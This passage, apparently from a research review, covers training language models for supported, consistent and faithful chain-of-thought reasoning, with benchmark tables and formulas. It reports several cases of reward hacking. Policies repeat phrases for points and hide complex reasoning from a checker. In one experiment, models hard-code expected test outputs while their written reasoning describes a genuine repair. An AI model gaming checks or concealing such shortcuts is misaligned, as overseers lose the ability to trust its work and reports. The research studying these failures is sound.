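The policy learned to earn these points by repeating itself. When asked which of two films had the director who was born first, one model repeatedly restated who had directed each film. It gave both birth dates but never compared them. Nie and colleagues therefore added a penalty for repeated phrases and another for sentences that closely paraphrase an earlier one. The second penalty grows with each further paraphrase, but it cannot push a supported sentence's reward below zero.

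They trained three models on 8,000 questions and tested them on five sets of questions with supplied passages. They used Qwen3-32B to judge whether the passage supported each answer. Accuracy here measures word overlap with the reference answer. Each cell gives the share of supported answers, then accuracy, both as percentages averaged over the five sets.

| Training | DeepSeek, 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
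|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| FSPO, rebuilt | 69.5 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

Nie and colleagues report that FaithRL beat the best baseline by an average of 7.29% in accuracy and 1.73% in support. These appear to be relative gains, because the absolute differences average about 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The gain in support is doubtful for Qwen3-1.7B, where FaithRL scored only 0.2 points higher than a model trained on a larger model's answers, less than the variation between repeated runs.

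The ablations on the DeepSeek model suggest that the explicit step rewards contributed little to support. Without the restarts, support fell to 67.2%, one point above the untrained model, and accuracy fell to 54.3%. Removing the penalty for repeated phrases reduced support to 74.1% and accuracy to 54.7%. Removing the penalty for paraphrases lowered each by less than two points.

The reasoning improved when scored by a judge that had no part in training. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for correct answers and from 40.6% to 13.9% for wrong ones. Some of this drop may have come from leaving out risky steps, since training with FaithRL used far fewer tokens per sample than training with GRPO. But accuracy rose, so the model had not generally left out steps it needed.

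The share of supported answers on the adversarial questions rose from 40.5% to 65.5% with FaithRL and to 52.9% with GRPO, even though GRPO had made the reasoning less well supported. The researchers had chosen these questions because the untrained model failed on them, so almost any change in its behaviour could have looked like progress.

### Agreement between reasoning and answer

Exam questions in law and medicine often come with an answer key but no passages for checking the reasoning steps. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a legal exam with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option, from 7% to 31%.

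CLARITY penalises these contradictions. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters reads the reasoning without the final answer and lists the options that the reasoning supports. The response receives a penalty if the list is unclear or differs from the final answer. The checking model only has to recognise phrases such as "option B is invalid", so it needs no legal or medical expertise.

The smallest models could not do even this simple task reliably. Measured against DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94% of contradictions, a 1.5-billion one caught 40%, and a 0.5-billion one caught 21%. When the 1.5-billion checker supplied the reward, the model being trained shifted to simple, superficial reasoning that a weak checker could follow. Using the larger checker from the start of training also caused problems, as responses became much shorter and discussed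 the options less explicitly. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to hide complex reasoning to avoid penalties.

CLARITY trains the model in two stages. The first stage uses 500 questions, and a pattern-matching program rewards responses that discuss one option at a time, whether or not the answer is correct. The second stage drops this requirement and rewards consistency and exactly correct answers. By then the model states its judgements explicitly, so the checker can assess them. Responses that treat the question as a whole gradually returned during the second stage, then levelled off. CLARITY also makes easy training questions harder by recombining their options.

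On average across the two fields, CLARITY raised the share of answers that were both correct and consistent from 51.4% under standard training to 58.9%. The paper reports this 7.5-point increase as a gain in accuracy. Accuracy without the consistency requirement hardly changed, at 61.3% with CLARITY and 61.1% with standard training. The two-stage procedure without the recombined questions lowered it to 59.3%.

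The counts for the 2,114 legal test questions show where the extra consistency came from.

| Training | Consistent and correct | Consistent but wrong | Inconsistent but correct | Inconsistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 951 | 513 | 285 | 365 |
| CLARITY | 1,150 | 840 | 42 | 82 |

The share of consistent responses that were correct was 65% after standard training but only 58% after CLARITY. Consistency had become more common but was weaker evidence of a correct answer. Readers can also use contradictions to notice that something is wrong, but only 9% of wrong answers came with a contradiction after CLARITY, compared with 42% after standard training.

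The reasoning may still have improved somewhat. Qualified lawyers and doctors rated samples of 50 responses for the validity of the reasoning and conclusion, and the average rating rose from 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5. In law, it rose only from 3.0 to 3.1.

### Consistent, supported and wrong

The Orwell question shows how a wrong answer can pass such checks. Suppose the supplied passage gives only the year of publication, 1949, and the model writes two steps:

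1. Orwell wrote the novel in 1949.
2. 1984 − 1949 = 35, so he wrote it 35 years before 1984.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does step 2 follow from step 1? | Yes |
| Does the final answer match the reasoning? | Yes |
| Does the passage support step 1? | Yes, if the checker confuses writing with publication |
| Is the answer correct? | No, it should be 36 |

This response would score higher on a check of its logic than the earlier one, which contained a faulty subtraction. Grading against an answer key would reverse the ranking, because only the earlier response reached the correct answer. Both start from the same false date, and finding that error takes knowledge from outside the passage.

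Ma and colleagues built a reward model for this situation that judges each sentence of an answer, not the chain of thought. The model first decides whether the supplied documents support the sentence, then writes a short rationale, and finally decides whether the sentence is true. They trained it to do this on about 84,000 sentences from answers to search-engine queries. One group of annotators had labelled whether the documents supported each sentence, and other annotators had then judged whether it was correct, using any sources they liked.

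The model is still poor at finding false sentences. Its F1 score on them, which combines the share of false sentences it catches with the share of sentences it flags that are actually false, was 0.345, compared with 0.319 for a model trained only on correctness labels. Scores this low mean that each model misses most errors, raises many false alarms, or both.

Ma and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy using a reward model that judges support before correctness, together with a second that compares answers for usefulness. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the number of fully correct answers rose from 48 to 59 on 94 difficult queries, and from 66 to 86 on 100 questions from a public set. Training with the usefulness model alone raised the numbers to 53 and 76. The researchers did not train a policy with a reward model that judges only correctness, so these results cannot show whether judging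 support first contributed to the improvement.

### What reward models respond to

Step-level training assumes that a scoring model can detect whether the reasoning solves the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on four mathematics reward models in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They also paired solutions with the wrong questions and replaced the numbers in questions with random ones.

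Removing the question changed the scores least. Removing all the steps changed them greatly, as did replacing the numbers, especially on simple word problems. To see whether these changes mattered, Xu and colleagues had reward models choose the best of several sampled solutions. The table shows the chosen solutions' average accuracy on four benchmarks, for two reward models paired with different solution-writing models.

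| What the reward model received | Skywork, best of 16 (%) | Llama-based, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution only | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Wrong question and full solution | 64.7 | 24.0 |

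Without the question in the input, Skywork kept nearly all the benefit of selection and the Llama-based model kept about 70%. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on coherence rather than on whether they answer the question.

The results show that these reward models can rank solutions without the question, but not that they ignore it when they have it. A written solution often repeats the numbers in the question, so a model can check much of the work without seeing the question. When the models were given the wrong question, their selection of solutions became almost useless. A good judge would also do badly in that case, because none of the solutions would answer the question it had received.

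The experiments also involved no training. A model trained to raise its score might learn to write coherent solutions to an easier problem than the one posed, and testing the reward model on ordinary solutions would not show whether it could catch this.

### Effects on long answers

Better reasoning steps do not necessarily produce better long answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of applying a factual reward. One checked every claim in the chain of thought, another checked only the final answer, and the third had the model summarise its reasoning and checked the summary. As in the all-or-nothing method described earlier, a single unsupported claim removed the whole factual reward.

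Checking the full chain of thought improved answers based on a supplied document but worsened answers to LongFact's open questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the checker treated tentative ideas as final claims, even when the model later corrected them. Any step checker faces this difficulty, because good reasoning may state a false possibility to reject it. Wang and colleagues also found that supervising the chain of thought did not significantly improve long answers, and that checking all of it took a lot of computation.

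They used the summary version for their main experiments, alongside training on final answers alone. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct claims, with the average number of claims per answer in brackets. Of the three tests, only FACTS Grounding supplies a document.

| Model and training | FACTS Grounding | FActScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 83.6 (8.5) | 28.7 (16.6) | 89.9 (22.6) |
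| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 92.6 (4.5) | 52.2 (5.2) | 96.2 (11.2) |
| Qwen3-4B, summary checked | 93.1 (4.2) | 75.7 (8.0) | 97.3 (14.7) |
| MiMo-7B, none | 85.2 (14.2) | 19.1 (19.7) | 84.7 (23.3) |
| MiMo-7B, answer only | 95.4 (6.2) | 32.7 (9.6) | 90.5 (15.9) |
| MiMo-7B, summary checked | 94.0 (5.4) | 27.2 (11.3) | 91.2 (15.9) |

Checking the summary made a large difference only for Qwen3-4B on FActScore. The model gave about 6.1 correct claims per answer with this check, 2.7 when training checked only the answer, and 4.8 before training. MiMo-7B did slightly worse on the same test with the summary check. Each model answered only 100 of the test's questions.

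In most of the other comparisons, training raised the percentage of claims that were correct but reduced the number of correct claims. On FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B's correct claims per answer fell from about 12 to between 5 and 6. Refusals also account for part of the improvement in whole-answer scores, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims as correct, and the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the FActScore questions.

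## Training written reasoning to reflect what determined the answer

Checking a reasoning step against evidence shows whether the step is true, but a true step may not have influenced the answer. In the bridge example, a model that took its answer of 1934 from the user's guess could write accurate sentences about the construction work without mentioning the guess. Several research groups have therefore trained models on measures of reasoning faithfulness.

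Faithful reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer, as it did when the model openly followed the user's guess and gave a false date. Improving faithfulness therefore does more to make a model honest about its reasons than to reduce hallucination. It can still make the model easier to rely on, because a reader who sees that an answer rests on a guess can discount it.

### Testing a process that nobody can see

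Nobody can measure reasoning faithfulness directly, because there is no record of a model's internal process. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that human raters can't judge it either, since nobody can trace how billions of parameters combine to produce an answer. Researchers instead change the reasoning, the model or the question, and check whether the model behaves as it would if its reasoning were faithful.

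| Test | What the researchers do | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The answer changes |
| Inserted mistake | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
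| Attribution overlap | Estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed to the reasoning and to the answer | The same words matter for both |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget the content of one step | The answer changes |
| Changed question | Show the reasoning to another model, which predicts the answer to an altered question | The prediction is right |

Sun and colleagues score the first four tests by how far the probability of the original answer falls. If a model gives the answer 1934 a probability of 0.9 with its full reasoning and 0.5 with a third of that reasoning removed, the early-answering score is 0.4. A score near zero suggests that the model had settled on its answer without the missing part. In the paraphrase test, the ideal score is zero. The unlearning score is the share of reasoning steps that change the answer when unlearned.

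A misleading explanation can pass most of these tests. Suppose the user's guess leads a model to write a false argument for 1934, without mentioning the guess, and then base its answer on that argument. Cutting or corrupting the argument changes the answer, but rewording it does not. Attribution overlap is also high, because the guess contributes to both the argument and the answer. Removing the guess from the question does reveal the problem, because the model then gives another year, although anyone who had read its argument would have predicted 1934.

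Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object more broadly, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that many of these tests look only at outputs and so measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. A model can pass them even if it works quite differently when explaining an answer than when choosing one. Their measure, CC-SHAP, is the attribution test in the table. It estimates each input word's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, and its scores run from −1 to 1. In one of their examples, the output tests labelled a model faithful, but CC-SHAP showed that different parts of the input drove its prediction and its explanation. Even so, they call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

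This kind of consistency is between an explanation and the model's behaviour, whereas the self-consistency defined earlier is agreement among repeated answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats the faithfulness tests as further forms of self-consistency and proposes using them as training objectives. The objection means that developers need to check these scores, like any other auxiliary score, with tests that training did not use.

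### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the changed-question test into a training method, CST. A second model, the simulator, reads a question together with the trained model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the trained model would answer to a changed version of the question. Each round of training has five steps:

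1. Create pairs of questions. In one setting, a program adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key, and the changed question is the same one without the cue. In the other setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts keep only related questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagree, so that the simulator has to rely on the reasoning.
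2. Run the model on both questions. It writes one chain of thought for each question with a cue and 16 for each question in the more general setting.
3. Score the reasoning. It counts as faithful if the simulator predicts the model's answer to the changed question correctly. The simulator also makes a prediction from the original answer alone, which shows how much the reasoning helped.
4. Rewrite the failures. An untrained copy of the model rewrites unfaithful reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, with up to ten attempts. In the cue setting, the new version says outright that the cue influenced the answer.
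5. Train on the faithful versions as positive examples and the unfaithful ones as negative examples.

The loss for a question $x$ is

$$L = -R\log p(r^+, y^+|x) - \lambda R\log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^-|x) + \epsilon\right)$$

where $r^+$ and $y^+$ are faithful reasoning and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ are the unfaithful reasoning and its answer. The first term makes the faithful version more likely and the second makes the unfaithful one less likely, with $\lambda = 0.4$. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is 5 if the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse, and smaller otherwise.

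Reasoning usually helps the simulator only when a cue has changed the model's answer, because the simulator rarely detects this from the answer alone. Giving these examples extra weight therefore trains the model to follow cues as well as to disclose their influence. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models. Higher weights can increase this influence, and lower weights can reduce it while still making it easier to detect.

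They measured detection with

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator correctly labels as influenced. The false-alarm rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. A simulator that never attributes an answer to the cue has a G-mean of zero, even if cues rarely influence answers.

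The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Training raised G-mean by 35 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. Predictions from the answer alone hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. The gain also carried over to unfamiliar subjects. After training only on MMLU, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions.

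Telling the open model Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 from training. An earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning, has a language model edit reasoning that omitted a cue's influence so that it mentions that influence, then fine-tunes on the result. It gained 5 points in Hase and Potts's comparison, against 27 for CST.

Rewriting also made training faster. G-mean reached 78% in two hours with rewriting, while reinforcement learning on the same reward without rewriting took more than ten. On cues not used in training, G-mean reached 81% with rewriting and levelled off near 67% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, whereas with rewriting it was 133 words. Longer reasoning probably tended to be more faithful at the start of training, and reinforcement learning strengthened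 that association.

In one example, a woman asked whether it had been wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and added that she thought not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion, called the act minor and answered "no", without saying that her opinion had swayed it. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, said it would adopt her view, and answered "no". Training had improved the model's account of its reasons without changing its answer. The training was not meant to make models resist such cues, and it lowered accuracy by a point or two on most tests.

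### Where the prediction method fails

The gains were much smaller for general changes to a question. On the logic questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. Seeing the reasoning gave it an advantage of 1.5 points over seeing the answer alone before training, and 2.4 points after. On one of the ethics sets, this advantage grew from 1.5 to 3 points. On two other sets, the simulator improved only because the model's answers had become easier to predict, and on MMLU it did not improve.

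A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They put the cue in the changed question instead of the original one, so the model had to say in advance how a cue would affect it. At test time, it could only guess which cue to discuss, because an arbitrary change to a question is hard to foresee.

Training helped much less with cues that argue against an option, such as a fake programming comment marking it as incorrect. These dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answer 18% of the time, nearly as often as the 22% for cues in favour of an option. Training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for the persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% for the dissuading ones. Hase and Potts had trained on the dissuading cues directly, so a failure to transfer from one kind of cue to the other does not fully explain the small gain. The model learned the training examples perfectly but still did badly on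 new questions with the same cues.

All the questions had two options, so marking one as wrong gives the same information as marking the other as right. A model that had learned to recognise what changed its answer should have handled both kinds of marking. It seems more likely that the model learned to report a familiar pattern, in which it gives the answer recommended in the prompt. Hase and Potts point to language models' difficulty with negation. They also found no transfer between the cue setting and the general setting, and conclude that training may need a wide variety of changed questions.

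### Does training on one test improve the others?

Most methods in this area target a single kind of faithfulness. Sun and colleagues describe FRODO as training a model to prefer correct reasoning over altered versions that support other answers. FRIT trains a model towards reasoning in which changing the steps changes the answer. A gain on the chosen test could reflect a general improvement in faithfulness or adaptation to that test alone.

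Sun and colleagues built FaithMATE to find out whether training a model on one faithfulness test also improves its results on others. It samples 40 chains of thought for each question and scores them with one test. It then either fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring chain or uses DPO to make the model prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one. The researchers then apply all the tests to the trained model. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA for science and LogiQA for logic.

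They call attribution overlap and the four tests that alter the reasoning "contextual". They call unlearning "parametric" because it alters the model's parameters. Attribution overlap took about five minutes per answer, so they used it only for evaluation. The table shows how often training on one kind of test improved a score on another.

| Test used in training | Tests used afterwards | Improved on OpenBookQA | Improved on LogiQA |
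|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | Unlearning | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Unlearning | The four, plus attribution overlap | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | The other three | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |

Training on a contextual test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Five of the eight failures came from one model, Gemma3-4B, on LogiQA. Training on unlearning improved contextual test scores in 23 of 25 cases on LogiQA, but that count leaves out Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary fine-tuning, where four of the five scores fell. Including it gives 24 of 30, the same as on OpenBookQA. The results support a link between the two kinds of test, but training on unlearning was not clearly more dependable than training on a contextual test.

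The four tests that alter the reasoning agreed less well. If training had no systematic effect on the other scores, about 36 of 72 would still rise by chance. The actual counts are higher, but in many cases a model improved on the test it was trained on and got worse on a closely related one. The conflict was sharpest between inserted mistakes and paraphrase, where training on the first worsened the score on the second in 8 of 12 cases. A model that becomes more sensitive to every edit does better on the inserted-mistakes test, which requires the answer to respond when the reasoning changes, but worse on the paraphrase test, which requires the answer to stay the same when only the wording changes.

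Combining models did not resolve this conflict. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on early answering and another on filler tokens, then added the two sets of parameter changes. The early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler-token score from 0.15 to 0.38. Both were far higher than after training on either test alone. But the paraphrase score went from −0.02 to −0.04, further from zero.

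Most of the individual gains were small. The average improvement over all tests was 0.013 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.020 with DPO, on scales spanning at least 0 to 1. When the researchers inspected the largest changes on the contextual tests, they found the reasoning had mainly become more consistent with the final answer. Before training, one model chose a spa trip as the best option for health while arguing that it might do little for health. After training, its argument supported its choice. This is a real improvement, but in the kind of output consistency that Parcalabescu and Frank described.

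Training for faithfulness did not harm accuracy in these experiments. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in every run, by an average of 7.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.3 with DPO. On LogiQA, it rose in 17 of 30 runs, and the average change was below 0.1 points. The OpenBookQA gains may have come from fine-tuning the models on their own reasoning about such questions rather than from more faithful reasoning, because accuracy rose whichever test supplied the training signal, even where faithfulness scores fell. A control group trained on randomly chosen reasoning would distinguish between the two explanations.

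The unlearning test is also far too slow to run during reinforcement learning. It took about 20 minutes per answer on one processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering, because the researchers had to train the model to forget each step separately. Sun and colleagues measured how well the tests agree under training, and do not claim to have shown that any of them is valid.

### When faithfulness and correctness compete

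*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithful reasoning as reasoning that leads another capable model to the same answer. In the paper's method, REMUL, the trained model writes its reasoning, and a program makes three shortened copies that stop after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines. Three other models, called listeners, each continue all three copies. The reward is the number of these nine continuations that reach the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

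The researchers first tried adding a reward for correctness:

$$r = r_{\text{match}} + 3 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$$

This formula gives 9 points to a wrong answer that all nine continuations reach and 7 to a correct answer that four of them reach. When the two rewards were combined in training, the agreement reward rose more slowly than when it was used alone, and the correctness reward stagnated. REMUL therefore trains for the two goals separately, first using GRPO with the agreement reward alone and then fine-tuning the model on correct answers. The fine-tuning loss covers only the answer tokens, so this second stage does not directly train the reasoning.

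The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning questions. The hint column shows how often the model cited a hint in the prompt when the hint had changed its answer. One of the last two columns comes from asking the model for an answer at regular points along its reasoning, and is higher when the model needs more of the reasoning to answer correctly. The other comes from inserting mistakes at regular points, and is higher when the mistakes affect the answer more.

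| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hint cited (%) | Early answering | Inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Citing hints only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |

Training for agreement alone improved all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 3 points, while training for correctness alone raised accuracy but reduced faithfulness. The combined reward made the model less accurate than the original and worse at citing hints. REMUL kept roughly 60% to 75% of each of the gains in faithfulness and accuracy.

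Rewarding a model for citing hints raised its score on the hint test by more than 12 points, far more than any other method did. But its accuracy fell by about 5 points, and its answers depended less on its reasoning than the original model's did. With only the hint test, it might have seemed the most faithful model in the table. The researchers detected citations by looking for certain words, so the model could earn the reward by learning to write those words.

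An obvious shortcut to REMUL's reward is for the model to state its answer in the first few lines, so that every listener repeats it. This would have lowered the early-answering score, but the score rose on average. A general loss of accuracy, which would also make early answers worse, can't explain the improvement either, because REMUL's accuracy rose. But the gains are modest. One of the four sets had only 120 questions, and the hint test counts only those where the answer changed, so the 2.6-point gain on that set amounts to at most three answers.

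Training on questions closer to the test made the model more accurate without making it more faithful. When the researchers trained REMUL on questions from FOLIO, one of the four sets, accuracy on new FOLIO questions rose from 75.3% to 83.0%, but the share of changed answers that cited the hint fell from 63.0% to 61.3%.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that unsupervised reasoning may reveal things, such as an intent to misbehave, that training discourages a model from showing in its answers. Any scoring of the reasoning text risks losing this information. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its practice is to keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders during reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI has also reported that graders accidentally scored the reasoning in some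 training of recent models, which Redwood Research discusses in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* avoids this risk by leaving the reward unchanged. The method is based on the idea that information should travel from the prompt to the reasoning and then to the answer, with no direct path from prompt to answer. Faithful reasoning then has three properties. It is sufficient if another model can predict the answer from it, complete if the prompt adds almost nothing to that prediction, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

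The researchers measured sufficiency by the uncertainty of a separate model that sees only the reasoning. For the other two properties, they calculated how strongly the loss on the answer responds to a small change in each token. A large share of this sensitivity coming from the prompt suggests a shortcut, while a large share coming from the reasoning suggests that the model uses its reasoning. They tested the measures by comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and a DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. All three measures ranked Qwen3-8B higher, whereas another necessity measure, based on removing the reasoning, ranked the DeepSeek model higher. But comparing two models is a weak test, because even an uninformative measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly.

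Written reasoning can also count as complete while concealing what determined the answer. If a model follows a user's guess and writes a false argument that ends in the guessed answer, the argument is complete because the answer can be predicted from it just as well without the prompt.

The training methods keep GRPO's samples, rewards and advantages, and change only how the model learns from them:

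- The update mask stops answer tokens from drawing directly on the prompt while the program computes the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation intact but blocks learning along the same path.
- The CoT gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the parameter changes.
- FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt during the update, so that relying on it directly becomes less useful.

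On the arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, ordinary GRPO taught the model to follow hints without mentioning them. All four methods made mentions much more common, and the CoT gradient also made the model much more accurate when the hint was wrong. Reasoning counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, even if the model reached that number through false arithmetic and never said where it came from. The researchers therefore changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the reasoning. After ordinary GRPO, the answer depended more on the prompt. With both masks and the CoT gradient, it depended at least as much on the reasoning as on the prompt, so these methods had done more than add the number to the text.

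In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Nearly all their programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. Under ordinary GRPO, the models' reasoning described a genuine repair and almost never showed the table. None of the four methods stopped the cheating, but with all except the gradient mask, the table often appeared in the reasoning too, where a monitor could find it.

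The last experiment tested whether the effect extends to shortcuts that were absent from training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. The model trained with the CoT gradient solved problems without hints as well as the model trained with ordinary GRPO, and followed wrong hints about as often. When it followed a wrong hint, about 90% of its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly. Explicit acknowledgements stayed stable during its training, whereas ordinary GRPO made both explicit and implicit acknowledgements rarer.

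## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Most of the scores described so far compare an answer with something else, such as search results, supplied passages or another model's prediction. Self-consistency requires only the model's own answers, so developers can compute it for questions that nobody has answered, with little computation beyond the sampling that reinforcement learning already needs. But the score depends entirely on the model being trained, which can give the same false answer repeatedly as easily as the same true one.

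### Agreement between paraphrases

The supervised version adds to the ordinary loss a penalty equal to the divergence $D\big(\pi(\cdot|x_1),\ \pi(\cdot|x_2)\big)$ between the model's answers to two wordings of one question. A model that gives every question the same distribution $q$ has $D(q,q) = 0$ for every pair, which is the lowest possible penalty. The medical-imaging model that learned to answer "Yes" to everything had reached this solution. To rule it out, *Position* recommends combining any consistency term with a loss based on real data or rewards.

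A model can also become consistent on each question separately without becoming more accurate. In this invented example, a model dates the bridge to either 1932, which is correct, or 1934.

| Model | Probability of 1932, first wording | Probability of 1932, second wording | KL divergence | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 45 |
| Consistent and unsure | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 45 |
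| Consistent and right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
| Consistent and wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is the same for the last three models. If the unsure model always gives its most probable answer, it does worse than the original, because that answer is now wrong for both wordings instead of one. The task term and the starting probabilities determine which of these results training reaches.

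To find out whether a consistency term raises accuracy, developers have to compare training on both terms with training on the task term alone, because extra training on correct answers can raise accuracy by itself.

### Voting on the answer

Reinforcement learning can reward agreement among repeated answers to the same question. For each prompt, the model generates a group of solutions, a program extracts their final answers, and the most common answer serves as the label. A solution receives a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. Training otherwise works as it would with an answer key.

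A majority vote among a model's answers is often more accurate than a single answer, and *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a single answer as accurate as the vote. If a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote among 15 independent samples is right 79% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only 21% of the time.

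Suppose that 9 of 16 samples share a wrong answer, 5 are right and the other 2 give different wrong answers. The average reward is 9/16, or 0.56. The table gives the advantages before division by the standard deviation, which would roughly double them.

| Final answer | Samples | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer | 9 | +0.44 | −0.31 |
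| Right answer | 5 | −0.56 | +0.69 |
| Other wrong answers | 2 | −0.56 | −0.31 |

The vote makes the right answer less likely, as well as the stray errors. If all 16 samples give the same wrong answer, every advantage becomes zero.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposition that if only the most common sampled answer is rewarded, gradient ascent drives $\pi(y^*|x)$ to 1, where $y^*$ is the policy's most probable answer to the prompt $x$. If $y^*$ is wrong, the model becomes certain of a wrong answer.

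As long as $y^*$ wins the vote, the average reward equals the probability $p$ of giving $y^*$, so the reward can grow only if $p$ grows. If the policy converts answer scores into probabilities with a softmax, the slope of the average reward with respect to the score of $y^*$ is $p(1-p)$, which stays positive until $p$ reaches 1. A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ changes little, because the best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of $y^*$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, odds of 9 to 7 become about 28,000 to 1.

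This argument treats each prompt separately. Across prompts, a model can also earn full reward more simply, by ending every response with the same answer whatever the question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

### Rewarding a direct path to the answer

Their remedy, CoVo, replaces the vote with two measures of how steadily the reasoning leads to its answer. It divides each solution into steps and, before each step, calculates the policy's probability for each final answer that appeared in the group. Consistency is the share of these points at which the solution's own answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last point at which another answer is more probable, as a fraction of the solution's length. If a solution has ten points, numbered from 0, and another answer is more probable only at points 0, 1 and 3, its consistency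 is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.3.

These measures separated right answers from wrong ones well. On MMLU, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones, while volatility averaged 0.31 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones.

The simplest CoVo reward is consistency minus volatility, averaged over the solutions that share an answer. The main version represents each solution as a vector, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle. The reward for an answer is the length of the sum of its vectors, divided by the number of solutions. This formula penalises differences in volatility within the group more than volatility itself. If every solution has a volatility of 0.9, the vectors all point the same way, and the reward is the same as if every solution had a volatility of 0.1. CoVo also adds a bonus for improbable steps, which is meant to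 keep the solutions varied.

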